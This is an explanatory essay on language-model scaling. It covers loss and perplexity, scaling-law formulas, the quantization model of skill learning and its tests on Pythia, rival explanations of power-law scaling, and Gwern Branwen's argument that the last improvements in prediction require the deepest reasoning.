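# Whether skills learned at larger scale are rarer, harder or more valuable

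## What training loss measures and what the question asks

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers collect an enormous amount of writing and code, split it into tokens (words or parts of words), and adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting each token from the tokens before it. Since 2020 researchers have known that prediction improves in a regular way with more parameters, more text and more computation. A company can therefore estimate how well a model will predict text before paying to train it, but it can't tell from that estimate what the model will be able to do.

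The quantization model formalizes the view that each tenfold increase in scale adds skills that are needed less and less often to predict text. The essayist Gwern Branwen has argued that the last small improvements in prediction require the deepest reasoning. These views conflict less than they appear to, because a skill can be rare without being hard, and a rare or hard skill can have no value.

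### Loss, nats and bits

At every position in a text, the model gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. It is 0.69 nats if the model gave the correct token a probability of 50%, 2.3 at 10%, 4.6 at 1%, and zero at 100%. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Developers quote the average loss over a large sample of text outside the training data.

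Training loss is often reported as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss in nats. A loss of 2 nats is a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats prediction and compression as one task, based on the information theory result that anyone who can predict a text well can also store it in fewer bits. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants the industry to adopt perplexity as its common measure of progress. Comparing perplexity between companies requires care, because a vocabulary of longer tokens raises the loss per token without making the model worse. Some researchers avoid this problem by reporting bits per byte of text.

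### The power law and the floor

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Whenever a single resource was the bottleneck, loss followed a power law in that resource. For training compute the law is

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C is the compute, divided in the best way between a larger model and more text, and C₀ is a fitted constant. The exponent for parameters is 0.076 and for data 0.095.

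Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89. Ten times the parameters, with ample data, multiplies it by 0.84, and ten times the data by 0.80. A model at 3.00 nats per token would fall to 2.67 with ten times the compute and to 2.38 with a hundred times, so each tenfold increase lowers the loss by the same proportion but a smaller absolute amount. Under this formula, halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times.

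A pure power law predicts that loss falls towards zero with scale, but loss on text can't reach zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no amount of training will make the next token certain after the words "my sister's name is". Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, therefore wrote loss as a constant plus a power law. The constant is the irreducible loss, an estimate of the data's entropy, which is the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect model. The power-law term is the reducible loss, which comes from the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones and shrinks with scale.

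In 2020 Henighan and colleagues could not yet get a usable estimate of the constant for language. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted one with a formula that has separate terms for parameters (N) and training tokens (D):

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the irreducible loss, E, as about 1.69 nats per token, fitted to more than 400 models. This value is an extrapolation, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions for large models got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted runs widened.

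The significance of a small improvement in loss depends a good deal on how much loss remains above the floor. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a working floor of 0.593 bits per byte for one test. On that test, two Chinese models with publicly downloadable parameters, Kimi-K2-Base and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, score 0.638 and 0.682. DeepSeek's total loss is only 7% higher than Kimi's, but its reducible loss, the part above the floor, is twice as high (0.089 against 0.044). If the true floor were 0.55, DeepSeek's reducible loss would be 1.5 times Kimi's. Any statement about how close models are to perfect prediction therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody has observed.

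A model whose loss is close to the floor may still have useful things to learn. Henighan and colleagues trained models to generate small images, then fine-tuned them (trained them further) to name the object in a picture. As model size increased, the loss on generating images almost stopped falling, but classification errors kept falling along a smooth power law. The researchers concluded that much of an image's meaning may lie in the "last few bits". They also acknowledged that the errors might have kept falling only because pretraining on images keeps a large classifier from overfitting.

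### What an average leaves out

In the earlier example, the model's loss falls from 3.00 to 2.67 nats when its compute grows tenfold. That fall of 0.33 nats is the share of tokens on which prediction improved multiplied by the mean improvement on those tokens. Every token could improve by 0.33 nats, which would raise the probability of each right token by a factor of about 1.4. (Tokens that were already near certainty can't improve that much, so a perfectly even gain is an idealisation.) Or nine tokens in ten could stay unchanged while the tenth improves by 3.3 nats, say from a probability of 3% to one near 80%. To a user, an even gain would look like a general improvement and a concentrated one like a new ability, but the developer's loss curve would be the same in both cases.

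A skill that helps on very few tokens has too small an effect to see in the loss curve. If it lowers the loss by 5 nats on one token in a million, it lowers the average by 0.000005 nats. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that two runs differing only in their random starting point differ in loss by about 0.02 nats, four thousand times as much. The effect on the average would be the same whether that token belonged to the decisive line of a proof or the address of a closed cinema.

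Henighan and colleagues measured the loss on a thousand individual images across models of increasing size. The loss on nearly every image fell along the same kind of smooth curve as the average, and a brief check of text passages showed the same pattern. This is evidence against the idea that scale improves a few examples and leaves the rest unchanged. It does not show whether gains are spread as widely across skills, because a passage contains many tokens and its loss is an average over easy and difficult ones.

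Loss still predicts performance well within one kind of data. In the same work, models of different sizes were tested on mathematics problems harder than any in their training set, and those with equal training loss did about equally well regardless of size. But loss does not show which skills a model has learned. Kaplan and colleagues compared this to an economy, whose smooth growth gives no indication of which technologies lie behind it. In November 2026, OpenAI published its models' losses alongside the abilities that had appeared at each level. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which level (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

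### Rare, hard and valuable

A skill is rare if its use frequency is low, meaning that it improves prediction on only a small share of training tokens. Knowing the name of a third-division football club's reserve goalkeeper in 1957 is rare in this sense, but it takes only one step of recall, and hardly anyone would pay for it.

A skill is hard if many steps or simpler skills must all work together for it to succeed. Researchers call the number of these steps or skills compositional depth. Adding a long column of figures without writing down the working is hard because each digit of the total depends on what was carried from the digits to its right. The skill isn't rare, since invoices, company accounts and statistical reports are full of totals, and it has almost no value as a service because a spreadsheet does it for free.

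A skill counts as valuable here if people would pay for it or if it makes other abilities possible. Proofreaders have long been paid to correct spelling and grammar, even though knowing correct spelling helps prediction almost everywhere in text and most corrections depend on only a few neighbouring words. A skill's value also depends on circumstances unrelated to the model. Once every word processor corrects spelling, people pay less for the skill, though it is just as common and as shallow as before.

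Only use frequency appears directly in the loss, as the share of tokens in the product described above. Depth enters indirectly, and it may affect what a model can do far more than it affects the average loss. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* illustrates this with an analogy from chip-making. If a task has 1,000 steps that must all go right, and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 37% of the time. If each step succeeds 99.99% of the time, the task succeeds about 90% of the time. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one, so it exaggerates the effect for models that check their work. Still, it shows how a model could gain a hard ability by becoming slightly more reliable at common things, without learning anything rare. Price does not enter the loss at all, since a token in a forum post counts as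 much as a token in a drug patent.

### Training after pretraining, and time to think

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. A third resource is computation at answer time, which a reasoning model uses to write out many intermediate steps before it answers. This uses more computation per question and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

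Later stages of training can change a model's capability a great deal while its pretraining loss barely changes. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses are roughly equal, but they score 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability, and Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of Kaplan's figures.

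In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the effect across 19 reasoning models with downloadable parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal pretraining loss, later ones scored higher by 6.9 points a year on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many standard tests. The best open models' scores rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress came from something other than better prediction of text, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. The share was larger at OpenAI for a time. Mowshowitz reads the company's published curve as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart.

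So an ability that o3 has and GPT-4o lacks is not evidence about what larger pretraining adds. But the effects of the two stages are hard to separate fully, because reinforcement learning may depend on what the model learned in pretraining. Pachocki takes this view and describes the other methods mostly as ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from training a predictor. If this is right, a model can gain a skill from larger pretraining that doesn't show until a later stage of training brings it out.

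### Why forecasters need the answer

A common way to forecast AI is to count orders of magnitude, which means estimating how much training compute companies will buy in the coming years and projecting ability from what earlier increases delivered. Epoch AI uses a refined version that separates the gains due to more compute from those due to better software. The count has become a less dependable guide. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI probably used less compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training, using a smaller model.

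Even a perfect count would not show which skills the next tenfold increase in a resource will add. If they are facts that text needs once in a billion tokens, each tenfold increase in spending buys less of what people want. If the gain is reliability over long chains of steps, the value of each increase could grow even as the reductions in loss get smaller. The same loss curve is compatible with both forecasts. Interconnects criticizes the plots in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, on these grounds. It expresses much less concern about the mathematics of scaling than about the stories of real-world effects that people attach to it.

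Forecasters also disagree about how much more pretraining is needed, if any. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, what models learn in the next tranche of pretraining has less effect on when that happens.

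In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted OpenAI's published figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact. If the acceleration is real, a year's progress in loss now equals what would have taken about seven years at the earlier rate. To predict new abilities from that progress, a forecaster has to know what kind of skills models learn at this level of loss.

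## The quantization model: skills learned in order of how often they are used

The quantization model is a theory of which skills a network learns as it grows, and in what order. Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed it in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) to explain why average loss falls smoothly as networks grow, even though particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly at a certain size. They suggest that a network learns many small skills, each of them suddenly, and that the average over so many small jumps looks smooth.

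Michaud and colleagues assume that knowledge comes in indivisible units. They call each unit a quantum, borrowing the word from Max Planck, who assumed in 1900 that energy does too. One quantum might be the ability to recall a single fact, and another the ability to continue a numbered list by adding one to the last number.

### What the theory assumes

The theory makes three main assumptions. First, prediction depends on a countable set of quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. Second, some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first, so a larger network has all the quanta that a smaller one has, and more. Third, the frequencies with which quanta are used follow a power law, in which the k-th most used quantum helps on a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

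To turn this into a formula, Michaud and colleagues assume that each token depends on at most one quantum, and that all quanta take up the same number of parameters and need the same number of examples to learn. They also assume that learning a quantum lowers the loss on each token that depends on it from b nats to a nats, with the same a and b for every quantum. Because each use then reduces the loss by the same amount, the most useful quanta are the ones used most often.

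This theory doesn't include difficulty. If all skills are equally hard to learn and equally helpful each time they are used, only rarity can cause a skill to be learned late. The theory alone therefore can't show whether skills learned late are also hard.

### From use frequencies to a power law in loss

The share of tokens on which the k-th quantum helps is

pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ is the Riemann zeta function, which here only makes the shares add up to one. A network that has learned the first n quanta has a loss of a on the tokens they cover and b on all the others. Its average loss is

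L(n) = a + (b − a) · (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

The sum in brackets is the total use frequency of everything the network has not yet learned. For large n an integral approximates it well, and the integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity is n^(−α)/α. This gives

L(n) = L∞ + C·n^(−α)

with L∞ = a, the irreducible loss, and C = (b − a) / (α·ζ(α+1)), a constant. Michaud and colleagues also tried versions in which the benefit varies from one quantum to the next. Several of these gave an exact power law, or one with a small logarithmic correction.

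The number of quanta cannot be observed, so the theory has to relate it to resources that a developer can count. If each quantum takes c parameters, a network with N parameters has room for N/c quanta. The reducible loss is then proportional to N^(−α), so the parameter exponent is α.

The data exponent follows from assuming that a network needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it. A training set of D tokens contains about D·pₖ examples of the k-th quantum, so the last quantum learned, the n-th, satisfies D·pₙ = τ. Solving for n gives n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and a data exponent of α/(α+1). The same exponent applies to training in a single pass over the text if the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often it is used. The data exponent is always smaller than the parameter exponent because each further quantum appears less often in the text than the one before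 but needs no more parameters.

Michaud and colleagues name Marcus Hutter's 2021 theory, *Learning Curve Theory*, as the closest forerunner of their model. In Hutter's theory, a learner acquires a feature as soon as it occurs once in the training set. If the frequencies of the features follow a power law, the average error does too, but the error varies a lot between training sets. Requiring many examples of each quantum instead of one reduces this variation. Michaud and colleagues also extended the idea to parameters and looked for the quanta in real language models.

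### What ten times more of a resource adds

Hoffmann and colleagues fit a parameter exponent of 0.34. With α = 0.34, a network with ten times as many quanta as a smaller one has 10^−0.34, or 46%, of the smaller network's reducible loss. It has nine new skills for every skill in the smaller network, and the last of them helps 10^1.34, or about 22, times less often than the smaller network's last skill. The 10,000th quantum would help on about one token in 800,000 and the 100,000th on one in 18 million.

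A further tenfold increase would add ten times as many skills as the previous one but reduce the loss by only 46% as much, so the average added skill would contribute about 1/22 as much to the reduction. This calculation does not depend on what a skill is worth or whether a user would notice its absence.

The result is different for data and for compute. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual estimate that training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A developer who splits a tenfold increase in compute evenly therefore gets only about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much data. The table shows the theory's predictions for each case when α is 0.34.

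| Increase in resources | Number of quanta grows by a factor of | Reducible loss that remains | Last skill becomes rarer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the parameters, with ample data | 10 | 46% | 22 |
| 10 times the data, with ample parameters | 5.6 | 56% | 10 |
| 10 times the compute, split evenly, if parameters are the limit | 3.2 | 68% | 4.7 |
| 10 times the compute, split evenly, if data is the limit | 2.4 | 75% | 3.2 |

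The theory predicts that ten times as much compute lets a model learn skills that are three to five times rarer. If data is the limit, learning skills 22 times rarer would take more than 100 times as much compute, split evenly between model size and data.

The loss column depends heavily on α. With Kaplan and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.076, ten times as many quanta would leave 84% of the loss, and the last skill would be 12 times rarer. Rarity depends less on α because its exponent is 1 + α, and α is small compared with 1.

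Michaud and colleagues suggest that the theory could help to forecast abilities. If researchers could estimate how often a skill would improve prediction in the training text, they could estimate how large a network must be to learn it. An ability would appear suddenly if it needs a single quantum, or several that are used about equally often, and would improve gradually if it draws on quanta from across the ranking.

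### A dataset with the skills built in

To test whether this mechanism can work in a trained network, Michaud and colleagues made an artificial dataset that meets the assumptions, using a task they call multitask sparse parity. Each input is a string of 0s and 1s. The first 500 positions contain a single 1, whose position determines which of 500 subtasks the network has to solve. The next 100 bits are random. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three positions among these 100, and the answer is whether those three bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. The network has to learn the positions from examples.

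Subtask frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4, so the most common subtask was about 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest. The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. In separate runs, they varied the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples.

On each subtask, the loss stayed flat, then dropped abruptly. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell smoothly, in line with the predicted power laws. The results for parameters were noisier than those for data. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network's random starting point may influence which subtasks it learns.

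The experiment shows that discrete skills with power-law frequencies can produce a smooth loss curve in a real network. It doesn't test whether text consists of such skills. Every subtask involved exactly three bits, so they were equally hard, and little besides frequency could determine the order in which the network learned them.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, ran similar tests. Among 64 parity tasks of equal complexity, the network again tended to learn the frequent ones first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning. The drop in average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop on a typical single task. In a related family of parity tasks, they set α to three different values. The fitted parameter exponents were within 6% of the predicted ones, while the fitted data exponents missed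 by 10% to 27% and were sensitive to which part of the curve the researchers used.

In Minniti and colleagues' version of the theory, a network first learns the skill with the highest ratio of use frequency to difficulty, where difficulty depends on which other skills it already has. The network can therefore learn a common skill late because it is hard. Minniti and colleagues have not yet tested their theory on natural language.

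### Looking for quanta in Pythia

Michaud and colleagues then studied natural language using Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. The models they used have between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens into vectors, and were all trained on about 300 billion tokens from the same text collection. They recorded each model's loss on each of about 10 million test tokens.

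For the six smallest models, the average loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, close to Kaplan and colleagues' figure. The largest model did not fit the line. The most common loss on individual tokens was close to zero, and the share of tokens with near-zero loss grew with model size. These tokens contributed little to the average, which came mostly from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits, where the model gave the right token a probability between about 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,000. In the parity task, each subtask was either solved or unsolved, but the losses in Pythia do not divide into two such groups.

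The loss on some individual tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most tokens it dropped at several. Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics and call a token monogenic if one quantum determines how well a network predicts it, and polygenic if several do. The loss on a polygenic token would fall gradually as networks learned its quanta one after another.

This explanation keeps the theory consistent with the gradual curves but makes it harder to test. A smooth learning process with no quanta would also produce gradual curves, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that it might be the simpler explanation. The sharp curves were not conclusive either, because each model size was trained only once and an abrupt drop on one token could have been chance.

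The researchers then tried to find the quanta directly. For a given token, they computed the gradient of the loss, which describes the small changes to the parameters that would most improve the prediction. If a network uses the same mechanism to predict two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions.

1. Take 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicts correctly, with a loss below 0.1 nats.
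2. Compute the gradient for each token and scale all gradients to the same length.
3. Measure the angle between each pair of gradients.
4. Sort the tokens into clusters whose gradients point in similar directions.

Many of the 400 clusters showed a recognizable skill. In most clusters the predicted token was always the same, usually for a shared reason. Some clusters captured a more abstract rule, such as one where the tokens were all numbers that continued a sequence. Others made no obvious sense. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is more critical and observes that quanta found this way often do not correspond to skills a person could interpret.

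Michaud and colleagues used the sizes of the clusters to test the third assumption. If the parameter exponent is 0.083, a log-log plot of how often each quantum is used against its rank should have a slope of −1.08. They measured a slope of −1.24 for clusters ranked between 100 and 1,000. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the prediction.

A slope in this range could also have other causes, including word frequencies. Word frequencies in ordinary text fall with a slope of about −1 (Zipf's law), and most of the clusters consisted of repeated predictions of one token. The clusters also contain no information about the skills that larger networks learn last, because all of the tokens were ones that a network with 19 million parameters already predicted well.

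### Michaud's reassessment

Michaud's January 2026 essay, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*, treats tokens that depend on several skills as a real complication for the theory, whose derivation assigns each token to one quantum. The essay also reports that the abrupt drops in loss on individual tokens vary with the random seed, which single training runs could not show. The seed is the number that fixes a network's starting parameters and other chance features of its training.

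If networks learned quanta in a strict order, predictions of a given token should improve at about the same network size in every run. The variation suggests that at least some of the drops were chance. It is still compatible with quanta, because quanta close together in the ranking are used almost equally often. With α = 0.34, for example, the 10,000th quantum is only 14% more common than the 11,000th, so chance could easily determine which one a network learns first.

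The exponents are a more serious problem. Hoffmann and colleagues originally fitted an exponent of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. The theory predicts a data exponent of 0.34/1.34, or 0.25, which is fairly close. But when Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same training runs in 2024, they got about 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, where the theory predicts 0.26. The basic theory cannot produce a data exponent larger than the parameter exponent, yet Kaplan and colleagues also found a larger exponent for data.

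Minniti and colleagues give more general formulas that can remove the mismatch by letting rarer quanta take more parameters. If the k-th quantum needs parameters in proportion to k^δ, the parameter exponent becomes α/(1+δ) and the data exponent stays α/(1+α). Setting α = 0.59 and δ = 0.68 then gives exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. A quantum ten times further down the ranking would need about five times as many parameters, so late skills would be larger as well as rarer. But these formulas have two adjustable numbers and can match almost any pair of exponents, so the match is not evidence that late skills are larger.

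This flexibility is a general weakness of the theory. Its defenders can attribute a gradual curve to many small quanta, a drop that occurs at different points in different runs to chance, and a wrong exponent to quanta that require unequal resources. Michaud concedes that no clean test could falsify the hypothesis.

The essay also shows that a smooth loss curve can hide skills a network never learns. If a network missed every M-th quantum, however large it grew, its loss would still follow a power law with the same exponent. The missed quanta account for a share M^−(α+1) of the gap between b and a, which is 4.6% if M is 10 and α is 0.34. This part of the loss never shrinks, so it looks like irreducible loss in a fitted curve. The rest shrinks in proportion to n^(−α) as before.

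A network can therefore follow its scaling law exactly while lacking a tenth of all skills, including some that are common in text. The exponent would be the same whichever tenth was missing at each level of frequency, even if it was the hardest tenth.

### Two further tests

The 2023 theory treats parameters and data as separate limits on how many quanta a network can learn. Xu and colleagues tested a formula that combines the two, based on Michaud's essay:

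L(N, U) = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

Here U is the number of distinct tokens in the training set, which a developer short of text may train on several times. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula has separate terms for data and parameters, so it implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount in a small network as in a large one. But if data and parameters both limit the number of quanta, extra data should help a large network more, because a small one lacks the capacity to learn the additional quanta.

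Xu and colleagues trained networks of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on between 100 and 400 million distinct tokens. The benefit of extra data did grow with the size of the network. The typical error of the quanta formula was 0.0125, compared with 0.0265 for Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which has one more adjustable constant. Their SoftQ variant of the quanta formula adds a constant for how sharply one limit gives way to the other, and it reduced the error to 0.0080. When fitted to the smaller training sets, SoftQ also gave the best predictions of the formulas for the losses at 400 million tokens.

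These results support the idea that parameters and data limit the same quantity. They are weaker evidence that this quantity is a number of discrete skills, because the formula uses only the total and would be the same if the total measured something continuous. The networks and training sets were also small by current standards.

The fit shows how uncertain the worked example above is. For networks of unlimited size, Xu and colleagues' SoftQ curve has an irreducible loss of 0.31 and a data exponent of 0.125, which corresponds to α = 0.14. Hoffmann and colleagues' figures are 1.69 for the irreducible loss and 0.34 for α. The two teams used different texts and amounts of text. Even so, a tenfold increase in quanta would leave 72% of the reducible loss with α = 0.14, compared with 46% with α = 0.34.

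In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for sudden learning during the training of a single network. They tracked the loss on each example separately and estimated how much of each change came from the network's movement in particular directions through parameter space. They then grouped examples whose loss had changed at similar times because of movement in the same direction.

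They tried this on a network with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but did not isolate the skill of carrying a one to the next column. At most 51% of the tokens in any group involved a carry. When the researchers also split the loss by direction, one group reached 97%. The ordinary curves showed no breakthroughs after the average loss had levelled off, while 35.5% of the groups had one when the loss was split by direction.

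The method gave similar results for a network with 40 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions the researchers examined, 22 produced at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The loss in these groups sometimes fell suddenly along one direction while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth.

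Polygenic tokens should show this pattern, and it is better evidence for them than a gradual curve alone. But it does not prove that skills are all-or-nothing. Kangaslahti and colleagues place a breakthrough where a group's curve bends most sharply, and every curve has such a point. The 35.5% is therefore the share of groups whose sharpest bend came late in training. The experiments also followed small networks over time, so they do not show what a larger network learns that a smaller one cannot.

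### Where the power law comes from

The quantization model assumes that use frequencies follow a power law but does not explain why. Beren Millidge (2025), in *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves*, argues that the cause is in the data. A network's design affects the constants in a scaling law, but any sufficiently expressive design will show a power law when trained on large collections of natural text or images.

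Millidge starts by breaking the variation in a dataset down into independent patterns and ranking them by how much of it each one explains. In natural data a few patterns explain most of the variation, and the contribution of the rest declines as a power law. Simple linear networks provably learn the strongest patterns fastest, and Millidge hypothesizes that ordinary networks behave in almost the same way. A network ten times as large would then learn ten times as many patterns, each worth less than the ones before. Millidge compares this to a larger telescope resolving finer detail in the same patch of sky, and calls the whole picture "pretty uncertain".

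Millidge suggests that natural data has this shape because it is hierarchical. Animals divide into groups, groups into species, and species into populations with their own habits. Each finer distinction comes up less often than the broader one above it, but there are many more finer distinctions. If the two effects roughly cancel, every level of detail contains about as much to learn as the level above, and a network keeps learning new structure however large it becomes. This also requires the world to be much more complicated than the network. A learner has nothing more to learn from a long record of coin tosses once it has estimated the coin's bias, even though the record looks complicated.

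If Millidge is right, how rare a skill is depends on the training text, which developers choose. Advanced mathematics is uncommon on the web, so a network trained on web pages would learn it late. If a developer adds enough mathematical text, those skills move up the frequency ranking and a smaller network can learn them, even though they are no easier than before.

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) derives a scaling law from word frequencies. Zipf's law leads to Heaps' law, which states that the number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length. With a further assumption, the amount of information in a passage also grows as a power law, which is Hilberg's hypothesis. Limits on data, parameters and compute then produce the scaling law. The derivation supports Millidge's view that the data is responsible for scaling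 laws, but it doesn't explain why the information in natural language grows in this way.

Some evidence suggests that power-law scaling does not require power-law data. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) cites Barkeshli and colleagues, who found power-law scaling on artificial data, such as random walks on graphs, with no explicit power law built in. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues also list proofs that power-law frequencies produce scaling laws in several simplified settings. Rare structure in the data can therefore cause a power law in loss, but such a power law does not prove that rare structure caused it.

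Cagnetta and colleagues have a rival explanation without quanta. They argue that more training data mainly lets a network use words further back in the text. The connection between two words weakens with distance, and in a small training set chance coincidences hide the weaker connections. This noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√D, where D is the size of the training set, so a larger set reveals connections over longer distances.

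Two measurable properties of a text then determine the data exponent. The first, β, describes how quickly the connection between words fades with distance. The second, γ, describes how quickly uncertainty about the next word falls as the reader sees more of the preceding text. The predicted exponent is γ/(2β). For a collection of simple children's stories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, which gives 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the prediction is 0.141. Both predictions agree with the loss curves of networks that Cagnetta and colleagues trained, without any constant adjusted to fit those curves. For the quantization model, nobody has independently measured how often skills are used and predicted an exponent from those frequencies with similar precision.

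In the quantization model, more data gives a network rarer skills, whereas in Cagnetta and colleagues' theory it lets the network use more of the preceding text. Training on ten times as many children's stories would let it use about 3.7 times as much. Distant connections are not necessarily rare, since stories constantly refer back to characters from many sentences earlier. So far, tests of their theory cover distances of only a few tens of tokens, while the largest current networks train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once.

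## The argument that the last bits of prediction hold the deepest reasoning

In the quantization model, all skills are equally hard, so a network learns a skill late only if it is rare. Gwern Branwen argues in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that what a language model learns last takes the most intelligence. The essay followed OpenAI's release of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, and Branwen tries to explain how that training could be enough to produce this ability.

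### The steps of the argument

1. People's writing reflects what they know about logic, causes, history and each other. A perfect predictor of that writing would have to model all of it.
2. A model learns the easy patterns first. It starts with the frequencies of letters, then learns which words exist, which words occur together and how grammar works.
3. Once a model knows these patterns, its remaining errors are in places where a good prediction requires causal reasoning, consistency over long passages or an understanding of what people think and want.
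4. Each of these abilities improves the prediction of only a few texts, and only slightly, so it barely changes the average loss.
5. People predict text better than the models of 2020 did, and the difference consists of everything those models failed to understand.
6. The last reductions in loss therefore require the most intelligence and are the most valuable.

Branwen illustrates the sequence with rough figures from watching small networks predict text one character at a time. A model that has learned nothing needs 8 bits per character. Learning letter frequencies and spaces brings this down to about 5, vocabulary and punctuation to between 3 and 4, and associations between words to just under 3. At about 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. Between 1 and 2, a few sentences at a time can pass for human writing. Branwen puts the figure for people at about 0.7.

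The later improvements in prediction are tiny. In one example, a woman named Janelle eats ice cream because she likes sweet things. A model that has not learned which names go with which pronouns would give "he" and "she" equal chances, which adds 1 bit of prediction error. Because the sentence has 73 characters, a perfect grasp of pronouns would reduce the error by only about 0.014 bits per character, although any human reader would notice the mistake. Branwen estimates that contradictions across a longer passage, such as a character who is alive and then dead ten sentences later, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

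The essay explains how such small gains could matter by comparing them to human decisions. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug of tea or walk down a flight of stairs, and actions like these make up most of a life. People differ more in how they handle rare choices, and one bad choice among millions can put someone in prison. A slight improvement in the average quality of a person's decisions could be very important if it affected those rare choices.

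The pronoun example and the analogy show that an average can hide something important, but not that the hidden part requires deep reasoning. Pronouns are common, and people find them easy. Refusing to drive home drunk can decide the course of a life but takes no great intelligence. Whether the last bits of prediction require deep reasoning depends on what remains in the loss once a model has learned the easy patterns.

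### What remains after the easy patterns

Some of the remainder requires reasoning. Branwen mentions a model that predicts ice cream will melt in a freezer, and one that can't follow a dozen dinner guests scheming against each other. But the remainder also contains names, dates and noise. When a local newspaper names the witness to a car accident, reasoning can't reveal the surname in advance. If a model gives the right surname a probability of 1 in 1,000, its loss is about 10 bits, the same as for guessing ten pronouns at random.

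Reasoning often means choosing between only a few candidates, whereas an unfamiliar name is one of thousands. A model that splits its probability evenly between "melt" and "freeze" has a loss of 1 bit whichever comes next. If it gives "melt" a probability of 99% and the next word is "freeze", the loss is at least 6.6 bits. In the Pythia models, most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits each. A network can therefore often lower its loss more by memorizing a name than by making a correct inference.

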